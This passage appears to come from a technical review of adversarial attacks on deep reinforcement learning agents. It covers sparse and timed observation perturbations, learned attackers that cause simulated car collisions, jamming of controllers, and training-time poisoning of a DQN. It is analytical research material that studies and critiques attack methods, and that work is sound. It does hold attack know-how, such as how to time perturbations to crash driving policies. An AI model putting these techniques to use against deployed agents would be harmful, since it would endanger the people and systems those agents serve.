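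The detector judges every step separately, so it should be about as likely to flag a given perturbed frame in a sparse attack as in a dense one, but a dense attack produces many more alarms over a game. Suppose a detector flags 80% of perturbed frames and 1% of clean ones, and a game lasts 1,250 steps. A clean game produces about 12 false alarms, give or take three or four. A uniform attack produces about 1,000 alarms, while an attack on five steps adds only about four, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation. Lin and colleagues' claim therefore holds if the defender has to tolerate false alarms, but not if the detector never raises any, because one alarm is then enough to reveal the attack, and all five perturbed frames would escape detection only about once in 3,000 games.

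Testing a detector at an attack rate of one-half can make its alarms look more reliable than they would be against an attacker who perturbs only a few steps. With the same figures, about 99% of alarms would be genuine at that rate, but only about a quarter would be if the attacker perturbed five steps.

A timed attack perturbs fewer steps, but it may also make each perturbed step easier to detect. The strategically-timed attack acts when the victim strongly prefers one action and tries to make it choose its least preferred one. The action probabilities should change most at those moments, and this detector measures such changes.

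An attacker who knows about the detector could corrupt the prediction as well as the policy by starting to perturb m steps early, where m is the number of past frames that the model reads. But attacking a single critical step would then require m + 1 perturbed steps. Lin, Liu and colleagues pointed out this extra exposure, although they tested only attackers unaware of the detector.

### Few pixels in few frames

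*Minimalistic Attacks* limits the number of pixels and frames attacked. In each attacked frame, the attacker may set n pixels to any value in the full range from 0 to 255. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates the best of ten candidates, searches for pixels that change the victim's action. It stops when it succeeds or after 400 trials. The attacker skips frames on which the policy's choice of action is uncertain.

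The most extreme result comes from Breakout, where changing one pixel in about six frames per game, out of an average of 535, cut a DQN agent's score from 224 to 13.7. A PPO agent's score also fell sharply, but that took 27 frames. In most of the six games, policies failed almost completely once the attacker could change up to four pixels per frame, though those attacks altered many more frames.

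Breakout's rules partly explain why so few frames were needed. The agent has five lives and loses one whenever it misses the ball, so five well-timed mistakes can end the game. A Pong agent has to lose 21 points before the game is over, so six perturbed frames could hardly do as much damage. A small step budget can therefore result from the game's rules as much as from a fragile policy.

Breakout also shows why the number of perturbed steps and the attack rate can diverge. Games became shorter as the attacker perturbed more frames, because the agent lost its lives sooner. Perturbing 50 steps of a game that normally lasts 1,000 would give a rate of 5%, but the rate is 25% if the attack ends the game after 200 steps. An attack rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the length of the game under attack.

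The search may take up to 2,400 trials for six attacked frames, and the attacker must also query the policy on the other frames to decide whether to skip them.

### Sharing a budget across steps or runs

A step budget counts every perturbed step equally, whereas a limit on total distortion lets the attacker distort the more important steps more heavily. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets a single L2 limit for the whole fixed dataset of recorded play, from which the victim learns without acting in the environment. The paper argues that strict local limits often waste budget, and that a global limit helps the attack blend into the data.

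The form of the limit affects how the attacker splits changes between records. For example, suppose changing one record by one unit is worth 3 to the attacker and changing another by one unit is worth 1. Each limit below would allow the attacker to change both records by one unit.

| Limit | Best split | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 for each record | 1 and 1 | 4 |
| Shared L2 limit of √2 | 1.34 and 0.45 | 4.5 |
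| Shared sum of at most 2 | 2 and 0 | 6 |

Huang and colleagues faced the same choice between L∞, L2 and L1, but for pixels rather than records. These norms suit a fixed dataset, where changing one record doesn't change the others. In a live game, an early perturbation changes the later observations and how useful it is to perturb each of them.

Lu, Lai and Xu (2025), in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, average the budget over separate runs of training. The true environment X is one of several possibilities, which differ in how actions lead from one state to the next. The attacker makes the victim train on an environment Y, drawn at random with probabilities that depend on X. Each replacement has a cost C(X → Y), and the attacker solves

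minimise I(X; Y) subject to E[C(X → Y)] ≤ B

where I(X; Y) is the mutual information, a measure of how much Y reveals about X. The approach comes from rate-distortion theory, which studies how much information must survive when a signal may be distorted by a limited amount on average. The random choice matters because a victim who knew of a fixed replacement could simply reverse it. If Y reveals nothing about X, knowing the attacker's method doesn't help.

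In one example, two environments are equally likely. Replacing the first with the second costs 1.5, and the reverse costs 2. The budget limits the average cost over runs, and the damage reaches its maximum at a budget of about 0.71, when the victim loses about 44% of the value it could have had. The attack costs nothing in some runs and 1.5 or 2 in others, which is at least twice the budget. A limit on average cost therefore constrains an attacker who repeats the attack many times, but does little to protect the victim in any one run.

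For games such as Atari, Lu and colleagues suggest drawing one random perturbation at the start of each training episode and adding it to every observation. This perturbs every step with almost no computation, so the gap between steps perturbed and computation is even wider than when Kos and Song reuse a perturbation.

### Limits on computation and flicker

*CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) allows the attacker only a few gradient steps per frame, using the current and past frames, because a perturbation that arrives after the agent has acted is useless. It attacks DreamerV3 agents, which act on a running internal summary of what they have seen. Each pixel value may change by up to 24 grey levels, and the attack runs from step 200 to the end of a 1,000-step episode.

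They also measure flicker, the average change in the perturbation from one frame to the next. They set no fixed limit on flicker, but they want it low because a rapidly changing pattern is easier to notice in a video. They argue that the agent's internal summary dilutes isolated disturbances.

CIVA handles both concerns by doing much of its computation in advance. It computes perturbations for 600 frames that lower the victim's estimate of its future reward, then extracts the 32 patterns that best describe them. During the attack, it adjusts only the strength of these patterns and blends each new setting with the previous one, which has a weight of 0.75. The table compares CIVA with the maximum-difference attack, PA-AD and UAP-RL, which adds one fixed pattern to every frame.

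| Attack | Pong score | Flicker in Pong | Walking reward | Flicker in walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | – | 952 | – |
| Maximum-difference | 7 | 4.4 | 935 | 9.1 |
| PA-AD | 17 | 4.0 | 787 | 20.0 |
| UAP-RL | 18 | 0 | 731 | 0 |
| CIVA | 3 | 0.4 | 704 | 0.6 |

Each result averages only five episodes, so CIVA's small lead over the fixed pattern in the walking task may not be reliable. Blending has a much clearer effect on flicker. Without it, flicker in the walking task rose from 0.65 to 1.75, while the loss of reward barely changed, from 26.1% to 26.8%.

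Wang and colleagues also report that CIVA takes about a tenth as long per frame as a search over all the pixels. They attribute this to adjusting 32 numbers instead of 12,288, but this can't fully explain the speedup, because each step still computes a gradient for every pixel before reducing it to the 32 patterns.

Attacking fewer steps can cause more flicker. A perturbation added to one frame in ten flickers because it keeps switching on and off, while a fixed pattern on every frame does not. If internal memory does weaken the effect of isolated disturbances, attacks on a few selected frames should also work less well on these agents than on the memoryless networks of 2017. Wang and colleagues did not test such attacks.

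### How much harm K steps can do

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) bounds the harm from attacks of different lengths, including attacks that last K steps. The attacks target teams of agents that try to earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost, a tally of unsafe behaviour, below a threshold. The attacker may perturb the observations of m agents, each by at most ε, and tries to raise the safety cost without lowering the reward, since a drop in reward could reveal the attack.

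For an attack on one step, the expected safety cost rises by at most

2m²εLc · (p + γ/(1 − γ))

where L measures how sharply the agents' policies respond to their observations, c reflects how much one agent's action can affect the cost, and p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state at the next step. The number of agents appears squared because perturbing more agents makes a change in the team's actions more likely and also allows a larger one.

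Because of discounting, the maximum harm from each attacked step is γ times that from the step before, so attacking the first K steps of an episode can do at most (1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ) times the largest one-step harm. With γ = 0.99, this factor is 9.6 for ten steps, 63 for a hundred, and 100 for an attack that never stops, so the first hundred steps account for almost two-thirds of the possible harm under this bound.

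These are upper limits, and the measured harm grew more slowly than they do as more agents were attacked. In a simulated task in which a robot hand turns an object, one of the four kinds of team had a safety cost of 7.2 without an attack. The cost rose almost linearly, to 13.2, 18.8 and 26.3, when the attacker perturbed one, two and three agents. With two or three compromised agents, the attack was strongest around ε = 0.06 and weakened at larger values. A perfect attacker could never do worse with a larger budget, because it could still use the smaller perturbations, so the decline shows a weakness in the search.

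The attack was also slow, taking about 0.6 seconds per step in simulation. Zhu and colleagues could pause the simulation between steps, but a real robot hand that acts several times a second would take its next action before the perturbation was ready.

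## At which steps does an attack do the most damage?

An attacker who can perturb only a few steps has to choose them during play, without knowing how the episode will end. The methods from 2017 compute a score at each step and attack if the score passes a threshold. Lin and colleagues score how strongly the victim prefers one action over another, while Kos and Song score how much reward the victim expects. Later methods predict the consequences of an attack, or train a second agent to decide when to attack.

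### When the victim strongly prefers one action

The strategically-timed attack uses a preference function

c(s) = max π(a | s) − min π(a | s)

which is the probability of the victim's most likely action minus that of its least likely one. The attacker perturbs the observation whenever c(s) is at least β, a threshold between 0 and 1. For a DQN agent, the attacker first turns the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax that Huang and colleagues used, after dividing each Q-value by a constant T. T is called the temperature, and a higher T makes the probabilities more equal. Lin and colleagues set it to 1.

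The timing rule is based on the assumption that a well-trained agent strongly prefers one action only when the choice affects its reward. The attacker acts when c, a score for the strength of this preference, exceeds a threshold β. In the Pong example, c is above β at step 84, where a perturbation made the agent lose the point, and below β at step 25, where one did no harm. The attacker uses a Carlini–Wagner perturbation to try to make the agent's least preferred action its top choice. The score suits this attack because it compares the action the agent would take with the one the attacker wants.

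Lin and colleagues tested DQN and A3C agents in five Atari games with a range of values for the threshold β, where a lower β means more attacked steps. The lowest attack rate that reduced the victim's return as much as the uniform attack did was, on average, 25% of the steps.

That figure depends on hindsight, because a real attacker has to set β before seeing the results. It also isn't compared with a baseline of attacks on randomly chosen steps. If attacking every step does far more than is needed to ruin a game, attacking a random quarter of the steps might ruin it too.

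*Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pan and Cambria, 2022) provides something close to that baseline. It scores an attack by averaging two numbers. The first is the share of the possible return that the attack removes. The second is the share of perturbations that change the victim's action, minus the share of steps attacked. The table shows the scores for attacks that use PGD perturbations. The learned attacker is a DQN that chooses at each step whether to attack.

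| Timing | Pong | Seaquest | Boxing | Ms. Pac-Man | Fishing Derby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Strategically timed | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Learned | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

"Uniform" seems to mean steps spread evenly at random here, although Li and colleagues credit the method to Huang and colleagues. An attack on every step could score at most 0.5, because the second number could not rise above zero. Strategic timing beat the uniform baseline in Pong, Seaquest and Boxing but lost to it in Ms. Pac-Man and Fishing Derby. The results split the same way with FGSM and Carlini–Wagner perturbations, so the difference probably comes from the games. The victim's preference seems to be a useful guide in only some games.

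Li and colleagues also mention papers in which the attacker does the opposite and attacks only when the Q-values differ little, to make the attack stealthier. A small perturbation can easily change the action in such a state, but the change usually reduces the victim's return only slightly.

### How the reward scale changes the score

The softmax makes c depend on the units of the reward. Suppose a DQN agent has three actions with Q-values of 10, 9 and 8. Dividing all rewards by ten leaves the best policy the same, but the Q-values become 1, 0.9 and 0.8.

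| Q-values | Probabilities at T = 1 | c |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 8 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.58 |
| 1, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.37, 0.33, 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 10, 10, 9, 9, 8, 8 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.12, 0.12, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.29 |

With β = 0.3, the attacker would perturb this state in the original game but not in the rescaled one. Dividing T by ten as well would restore the original score, but the attacker has to know to do this. Large rewards can instead push c close to 1 in very different states. Q-values of 100, 90 and 80 give a c above 0.9999, and so do 100, 50 and 0, so the attacker can't tell from the score which state offers more damage.

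The last row of the table represents a controller with two buttons for each action, much as Pong has six joystick actions but only three distinct effects. The duplicates halve c without changing the game.

A3C agents output probabilities directly, so the attacker doesn't need a softmax or a temperature. These probabilities can still be misleading, because training may make an agent almost certain of an action that is only slightly better than the others. The score then shows that the agent strongly prefers one action, but not how much reward it would lose by taking a worse one.

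A defence published in 2022 uses a similar gap without the softmax. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, give each state the weight

w(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

and train the policy to resist perturbations most strongly where w is high. In the example above, w falls from 2 to 0.2 when the rewards shrink, but every other state's weight also falls tenfold, so the ranking of states stays the same. Duplicate actions don't affect it either. For continuous actions, they find the highest and lowest Q-values with 50 steps of gradient descent.

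Liang and colleagues ranked sampled Pong states by this weight, and in the top-ranked state the ball was close to the agent's paddle. Removing the weight from their method made HalfCheetah agents less robust, and adding it to Zhang and colleagues' earlier defence improved that defence. This supports the idea that the gap identifies states worth protecting. It also suggests a problem for the strategically-timed attack, which would concentrate on the states where an agent trained with this weight is hardest to fool. Liang and colleagues tested only attacks on every step, so the size of this effect is unknown.

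### When the victim has much to lose

Kos and Song attacked their A3C Pong agent only when its critic's estimate V(s) on the clean frame was above 1.4. They wanted to disrupt the agent when it was close to earning a reward. With about 120 perturbations per game, this rule did much more harm than perturbing every tenth frame.

Because the two attacks used almost the same number of perturbations, this is better evidence for timing than the 25% result. But the attack based on the value estimate may have worked partly because it perturbed several frames in a row. The value estimate usually changes gradually, so the frames above the threshold probably come in runs, whereas the fixed schedule gives the agent nine clean frames after each perturbed one. Perturbing equally long runs at random moments would have separated the effect of timing from that of consecutive perturbations.

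A state can also have a high value without the agent preferring any action in it. If all of an agent's actions have a Q-value of 10, its expected return is high whichever one it takes. If its two actions have Q-values of 1 and −1, its expected return is lower but depends on which one it takes. A value threshold of 1.4 would select only the first state, while the preference function gives 0 for the first and 0.76 for the second.

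In Pong, a rule that attacks only when the agent's value is high may choose the steps just after the agent hits a winning shot, when moving the paddle can no longer affect the point. The rule would do worse in cart-pole. The agent earns a point for each step the pole stays up, so its value is highest when the pole is upright and steady. The value falls as the pole starts to tip, so the rule could stop the attack just as a wrong move becomes most harmful.

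The threshold of 1.4 also depends on the rewards and the discount factor, so it can't simply be reused in another game.

### Predicting the damage

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to measure the harm directly. (They are a different group from the one that developed PA-AD.) Their critical point attack uses a model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. At each step, the attacker does the following:

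1. Predict the state M steps ahead if the victim plays normally.
2. List the possible combinations of actions that the victim could be made to take over the next N steps, where N is at most M.
3. For each combination, predict the state M steps ahead, letting the victim act normally after the first N steps.
4. Compute the damage |D(s′) − D(s)|, where s′ and s are the predicted states with and without the attack, and D is a measure of danger that the attacker has written for this task.
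5. If the damage is above a threshold Δ, use Carlini–Wagner perturbations to induce those N actions. Otherwise wait one step and start again.

Sun and colleagues describe this as choosing the most damaging combination, but their pseudocode stops at the first one that passes the threshold. Because the method uses the absolute value of the difference, it can also count an attack as damaging when it helps the victim. If the victim is already heading for an accident, an attack that would prevent it produces a large difference.

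The danger measure requires knowledge of the task. For Pong and Breakout, Sun and colleagues multiplied the distance between paddle and ball by the probability that the ball was heading for the agent's edge. For the driving simulator TORCS, they used the car's distance from the centre of the road. They had tried predicted reward as a general measure, but it became inaccurate when predicted further ahead. A suitable formula is easy to write for a game with one ball and one paddle but would be harder for a game with many ways to lose.

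The model also needs a lot of training data, about 20 million frames. For Atari, it predicted the contents of the game's memory because the ball's position is hard to read from a predicted image.

### Straight roads and corners

The next table shows how many steps each method had to perturb in Sun and colleagues' tests. The methods include their antagonist attack, which learns when to perturb. The Atari counts seem to cover one ball or life, not a whole game.

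| Task | Strategically timed | Critical point | Antagonist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Breakout | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| TORCS | about 80 | 1 | – |
| Inverted Pendulum | – | – | 2 |
| Hopper | – | – | 1 |
| HalfCheetah | – | – | 5 |
| Walker2d | – | – | 3 |

Sun and colleagues contrast their critical point attack with the 25% of steps that Lin and colleagues had reported for strategic timing. In Sun and colleagues' own tests, however, strategic timing needed only 9.0% of the steps in Pong and 4.5% in Breakout. Both methods also gave their highest scores at similar moments in these games, so the critical point attack improves on a rule that already worked fairly well.

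The difference was much larger in TORCS. The preference function requires discrete actions, so Sun and colleagues trained an A3C driver with seven steering positions for this comparison. The strategically-timed attack had to perturb about 80 of the 400 steps in an episode to do as much damage as the critical point attack did by perturbing one.

The reason was that it attacked on a straight stretch of road, between steps 65 and 95, while the critical point attack targeted steps 105 to 135, close to a corner, where the car was unstable. Sun and colleagues explain that the driver earns more reward on the straight and so has stronger preferences there. The reward formula multiplies both the bonus for driving along the road and the penalty for leaving its centre by the car's speed. A steering error at high speed therefore loses the driver more reward per step, even if there is plenty of room to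 correct it. This resembles the problem with reward units, except that the scale changes within a single episode.

The critical point attack also sometimes predicted the critical moments wrongly. Its predictions were 81.5% accurate when Sun and colleagues attacked a driving agent with continuous steering.

### Choosing the action as well as the moment

Good timing helps an attack little if the perturbation pushes the victim toward the wrong action for the attacker's purpose. In the two-state example used earlier to compare attack objectives, encouraging the victim's better action in the first state did the most harm. Leaving that state alone did less, and discouraging the better action did the least.

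*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with a small grid world, then presents a second one where timing isn't enough. In the second, the perturbation can only change "right" to "down", but the trap lies in another direction, so no schedule of attacks can lead the victim into it.

The antagonist attack learns both when to attack and which action to induce. A second agent, the antagonist, observes the state and outputs a number p and an action a′. If p is above 0.5 and the antagonist has attacked fewer than N times in the episode, it applies a perturbation intended to make the victim take a′. The antagonist's reward is the negative of the victim's, so the attacker doesn't have to define a danger measure.

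Sun and colleagues trained antagonists with limits of one to five attacks. On the Atari games, the antagonist needed to attack three steps, one more than the critical point attack did. They attribute the difference to the antagonist's lack of knowledge about the task. On four robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, it needed one to five steps after training for 8 million frames per robot. HalfCheetah took the most, perhaps partly because its episodes normally continue after it tips over, whereas one bad step can make Hopper fall and end the episode.

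### What each method has to know

All four methods need a way to compute the perturbation, usually using the victim's weights. The table lists what else each one needs to time the attack.

| Method | Information for timing | Set by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Strategically timed | The victim's action probabilities or Q-values at each step | β, and T for DQN |
| Value threshold | The victim's value estimate at each step | The threshold |
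| Critical point | The victim's policy and a model of the environment | D, Δ, N and M |
| Antagonist | Many practice episodes with the victim, including its rewards | N |

The critical point attack has to predict the results of many combinations at every step. In TORCS, it tried 200 steering angles and looked three steps ahead, which takes about 600 predictions per step. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, lists both this attack and the antagonist attack as training a model and then running it once per step, which fits only the antagonist attack.

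Inkawhich and colleagues adapted preference timing for an attacker who can observe the victim's inputs, actions and rewards but has no access to its network. They argued that training a copy of the victim on these observations would not be enough, because the data would come from only one policy and the copy could not learn which choices lead to later rewards. Their attacker instead predicts the next state for every possible action, estimates the value of each predicted state, and attacks when those values vary widely. They present this as a substitute for Lin and colleagues' function, but it comes closer to measuring how much the choice of action matters, because it compares the actions' consequences rather than using the victim's confidence.

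The learned attacker that Li and colleagues compared with the two simpler rules also does not use a threshold. It had the highest score in every game with PGD, but the comparison favours it because they trained it to maximise a reward built from the same two parts as that score. With FGSM in Pong, it scored 0.85, slightly below strategic timing's 0.86.

Its timing also didn't transfer well between games. An attacker trained on Pong scored 0.47 to 0.64 in the other four games, and one trained on Seaquest scored 0.04 in Pong. Even the middling scores may not reflect good timing, since attacking on every step can score 0.5.

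### Low-frequency attacks on driving policies

Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, developed the learned approach for simulated cars. They objected that threshold rules need manual tuning, and that an attacker who only minimises the driver's reward may cause harmless braking rather than a crash. Their attacker instead earns reward for safety violations such as collisions. This replaces the hand-written danger measure with a simpler one, so someone must still define what counts as harm.

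Their attacker also observes how many attacks it has left and which action the driver intends to take. The 2020 antagonist had a limited number of attacks but did not observe how many remained, although the best choice at each step depends on that number. Fan and colleagues also end each training episode once the attacker has used up its budget, because much of the training data would otherwise come from steps where its decisions have no effect.

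In a left turn across traffic, the attack caused collisions in more than 90% of episodes, in most cases within three perturbed steps. This task is well suited to sparse attacks because the critical period is only the few seconds when the car crosses the intersection.

A tight budget also makes the timing harder to learn. Most early attempts use up their few perturbations at the wrong moments and earn no reward, so the attacker learns little about what would have worked. *Sharpening the Spear* (2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, first trains an "expert" to copy successful attacks. It then trains a new attacker with a penalty for straying from the expert, and reduces the penalty as the attacker improves.

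The experiments used the left turn and a task where the car merges onto a main road. Episodes lasted at most 30 steps, and the attacker could perturb four steps in each. The table gives the collision rate and its standard deviation over five training runs, for drivers trained with PPO and two other algorithms for continuous actions, SAC and TD3.

| Driver and task | Learned from scratch | Guided by the expert |
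|---|---|---|
| PPO, left turn | 54.7% ± 9.7 | 63.7% ± 10.3 |
| PPO, merging | 82.5% ± 0.6 | 82.5% ± 3.1 |
| SAC, left turn | 72.3% ± 12.9 | 81.2% ± 3.9 |
| SAC, merging | 69.8% ± 4.0 | 70.3% ± 2.5 |
| TD3, left turn | 39.2% ± 22.9 | 80.5% ± 0.6 |
| TD3, merging | 65.5% ± 3.3 | 56.0% ± 5.9 |

The attackers used about three perturbations on average, so even these "low-frequency" attacks changed at least a tenth of the steps. The expert helped most in the left turn, where attackers trained from scratch had very uneven results. It barely helped in merging and made the attack on TD3 worse. The expert was a weak attacker in merging, and on its own it caused collisions in only 16% of episodes against the PPO driver.

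Learning when to attack can also take a lot of training. In these experiments, each attacker trained for 512,000 steps, about 37 times as long as the driver it attacked.

### Learned and greedy timing in jamming attacks

*Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) tests attack timing without perturbing observations. In its denial-of-service attack, the attacker jams the connection between a controller and a machine, and the machine keeps repeating the last command it received. The attacker decides only when to jam and for how long, which separates timing from the choice of action.

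The study compared three attackers on a simulated pendulum, a cart-pole and a two-dimensional quadrotor drone. The periodic attacker jams in regular bursts, regardless of the state. The greedy attacker predicts one clock tick ahead, and if the machine would move further from balance, it jams for as long as one decision allows. The learned attacker is a DQN trained on complete episodes.

Each machine had four controllers. One was a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard method from control theory, which sent a command at every tick. The other three were trained with reinforcement learning to send commands less often. The table shows six of the twelve cases, with the average jamming time in seconds over the episodes that ended in a crash. Every episode ended in a crash unless the table gives a percentage.

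| Machine and controller | Periodic | Greedy | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, LQR | 1.40 (3%) | 1.08 (87%) | 1.14 |
| Cart-pole, LQR | No crashes | 0.89 (95%) | 0.88 |
| Cart-pole, command every 0.32 s | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Quadrotor, LQR | 1.99 | 2.07 (58%) | 0.76 |
| Quadrotor, command every 0.11 s | 0.60 | 1.56 | 1.07 |
| Quadrotor, command every 0.21 s | 0.64 | 1.85 | 1.24 |

Only the learned attacker caused a crash in every episode of all twelve cases. On the pendulum, it saved little or no jamming time over the greedy attacker, which was already close to optimal. On the quadrotor with LQR, it needed about a third as much jamming time as the greedy attacker, which failed to cause a crash in 42% of episodes. Haroon and colleagues suggest that the quadrotor gives a planned attack more to exploit because it can crash by tilting too far or by moving too far sideways or vertically.

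In one cart-pole episode, the greedy rule missed the benefit of waiting. The greedy attacker jammed from the start and caused a crash after 0.64 seconds. The learned attacker waited about 0.24 seconds while the pole drifted, then jammed continuously and caused a crash 0.56 seconds into the episode, with about half as much jamming.

Haroon and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the number of jammed ticks, N, that a crash requires:

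N ≥ log(E_crit/E₀) / (2 log G)

where E is a squared measure of the machine's distance from balance, E₀ is its starting value and E_crit its value at the edge of the safe region. G is the largest factor by which one jammed tick can multiply the distance. For the quadrotor, the limit is five ticks. The proof uses a linear approximation of the machine, and the learned attacker needed about 19 ticks on average against LQR.

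The same analysis shows that, for a given number of jammed ticks, the upper bound on harm is highest when the ticks form a single block, because each gap gives the controller a chance to recover. But the learned attacker split its jamming of the quadrotor into 1.79 blocks on average and did better than the greedy attacker, which used a single block. Bunching attacks together is therefore a sensible default, but not always the best schedule for the real system.

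In the last two rows of the table, the periodic attacker needed only about half as much jamming as the learned one. Haroon and colleagues think its bursts happened to match the timing of the controllers' commands. They also blame the learned attacker's reward, which gives credit for any drift from balance, however small, and so encourages jamming when the machine is in little danger.

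## How did policy induction attacks corrupt an agent during training?

In January 2017, Behzadan and Munir attacked a DQN while it was still learning, so that the damage could outlast the attack. Perturbing a fully trained agent does damage only while the attack continues. They called their method a policy induction attack because the attacker tries to make the victim learn a policy the attacker has chosen.

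### What the attacker knows and does

The attacker can change any pixel of a frame by up to a limit ε before the victim sees it, but can't change the score, the victim's network or its learning algorithm. The attacker knows the format of the inputs, the reward function, and roughly how often the victim refreshes its target network. If the reward function is secret, the attacker can estimate it from the victim's behaviour. The attacker doesn't know the network's architecture, but can guess from the image inputs that it is convolutional.

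The attacker must also change a frame before it reaches the victim, by predicting the next frame, acting faster than the victim samples the screen, or delaying the frame. Behzadan and Munir suggest that an attacker in the physical world could rearrange objects or shine a laser pointer at them.

Before the victim starts to learn, the attacker trains a separate DQN on the attacker's own reward, which gives the target policy π†, and sets up a replica of the victim's DQN with random weights. The attack then repeats these steps:

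1. The attacker observes the state sₜ, the victim's action, the reward, and the next state sₜ₊₁.
2. The attacker looks up the action that π† would take in sₜ₊₁.
3. FGSM or JSMA finds a perturbation that makes the replica's target network rank this action highest.
4. The replica trains on the perturbed step, much as the victim will.
5. The victim receives the perturbed sₜ₊₁.

The attacker refreshes the replica's target network on the victim's estimated schedule, and relies on the perturbations transferring to the victim.

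### How a perturbed frame reaches the weights

The attack uses FGSM and JSMA, which were built for evasion, to poison the learning, so it doesn't fit neatly into either category. A perturbed frame can mislead the victim immediately, and it also enters the replay memory, from which training may sample it many times.

The victim's learning target is r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′), and the perturbation changes s′. Suppose the victim moves up and receives no reward, and the target network assigns values of 0.50 to "up" and 0.20 to "down" in the next frame. With γ = 0.99, the learning target is 0.495. A perturbation that changes the value of "up" to 0.40 and "down" to 0.45 makes "down" the top action and lowers the learning target to 0.446.

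Behzadan and Munir argue that such changes steer the victim towards the attacker's action, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. The update changes the value of the move the victim just made. It doesn't make "down" more valuable in the next state, because the target uses only the maximum value, not the action that produced it.

The perturbation can also influence learning through the victim's behaviour. If it transfers from the replica to the victim, the victim moves down, misses the ball and loses a point. The score still accurately reflects the miss, so later training should teach the victim that "down" was a bad choice in that picture. The attacker can craft new perturbations as the replica learns, but the reward signal counteracts them throughout training.

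### Three experiments on a custom Pong

Behzadan and Munir wrote their own version of Pong, with three actions and a computer opponent of modest skill. Without an attack, the victim needed about 1.5 million training iterations, or 16 hours, to win 51% of the time, and two weeks to pass 80%.

In the first experiment, the researchers saved the victim's target network at intervals during training. Each time, they drew 100 pairs of successive states from the replay memory and tried to make the network prefer a random action over its best one. JSMA always succeeded. FGSM with a fixed limit became less successful as training went on, losing about one percent per 100,000 observations. This decline is inconvenient for an attacker because the attack relies on the victim making fewer random moves later in training, and so acting on the perturbed frames more often.

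The second experiment was the transfer test described earlier, in which more than 70% of the perturbations also affected another network. Policy induction requires the other network to choose the particular action the attacker wants, and a perturbation can affect the network without causing that choice.

The third experiment ran the whole attack with JSMA. The attacker's reward was the negative of the game score, so π† was a policy for losing at Pong. The victim's reward soon fell below that of an unattacked DQN and stayed there.

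### Induction or disruption?

Behzadan and Munir said they aimed to induce an "arbitrary" policy, but their third experiment can't show that the victim learned π†, because a victim that had learned nothing useful would also lose at Pong. They could have separated the two explanations by counting how often the victim chose the attacker's action, or by picking a target policy with a recognisable style of play. Tretschk and colleagues later did something similar to the second option with an already trained agent, making it aim for the centre of the opponent's line.

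The perturbations also continued throughout the experiment, so the low reward may partly reflect a test-time attack repeated at every step rather than a bad learned policy. Testing the trained agent on clean frames would have shown how much of the damage remained without the perturbations.

A month later, Huang and colleagues described the attack as an attempt to prevent the agent from "learning anything meaningful". This fairly describes what Behzadan and Munir's results support, though it wasn't their stated aim.

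### One over twelve

In September 2017, Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems*, put a number on the result. They defined vulnerability as

1 / (lowest cost to the attacker of causing the greatest possible damage)

where the cost is at least 1, so vulnerability lies between 0 and 1. For the Pong attack, they took the cost to be the number of epochs before the victim's average reward diverged from that of the unattacked agent. This was 12, which gives a vulnerability of 1/12, or 0.083.

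The 12-epoch figure doesn't quite match the definition. Divergence marks the start of the damage rather than its maximum, and one attack that took 12 epochs doesn't show that no attack could take fewer. The count also depends on how fast the victim learns. Untrained agents play badly whether or not they are attacked, so the two agents' rewards can't differ much until the unattacked one improves. A slower learner would take longer to diverge and would seem less vulnerable.

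The same paper gives a power grid a vulnerability of about 1/3, because disconnecting three lines caused a cascade of failures. It gives a model of Al Qaeda's leadership network 1/4, for the removal of four people. Behzadan and Munir note that the unit depends on how one measures cost. Lines, people and epochs have no common scale, so these figures don't show that a DQN is safer than a power grid.

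### Recovery from intermittent attacks

In December 2017, *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* tested attacks that perturb only some of the training observations. Behzadan and Munir now gave the attacker the victim's current weights and used untargeted FGSM with a limit of 0.004, about one grey level. The attacker perturbed each observation with probability p, starting only when the DQN had nearly finished learning Breakout or Pong.

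With p at 0.2 or 0.4, the agent's return fell and then recovered, even though the attack continued. With p at 0.8 or 1, it didn't recover during the experiment. Behzadan and Munir suggest that recovery begins once the replay memory holds enough perturbed frames for random samples to represent them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the memory fills with perturbed frames sooner at p = 0.8, so those agents should have recovered first.

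They also tested the agents on clean frames, which the January experiment had not done. Agents trained with p at 0.2 or 0.4 played almost as well as an unattacked agent, while those trained with p at 0.8 or 1 played far worse. This is better evidence that perturbed observations can do lasting damage to what an agent learns, but it isn't evidence of policy induction, because the attacker had no target policy.

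The attack's effect also depended on how the agent explored. Some agents made occasional random moves, while others used NoisyNet, which adds adjustable noise to the network's weights. When p was 0.2 or 0.4, the agents that made random moves lost less of their return, but the NoisyNet agents began to recover after fewer iterations.

The paper's title refers to a further test, in which FGSM perturbed every frame after training. Agents trained under attack did better than those that weren't. However, the attacks during training and in the test used the same method and limit, and the DQN that Zhang and colleagues later trained in a similar way had no protection against PGD.

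### From observations to rewards and rules

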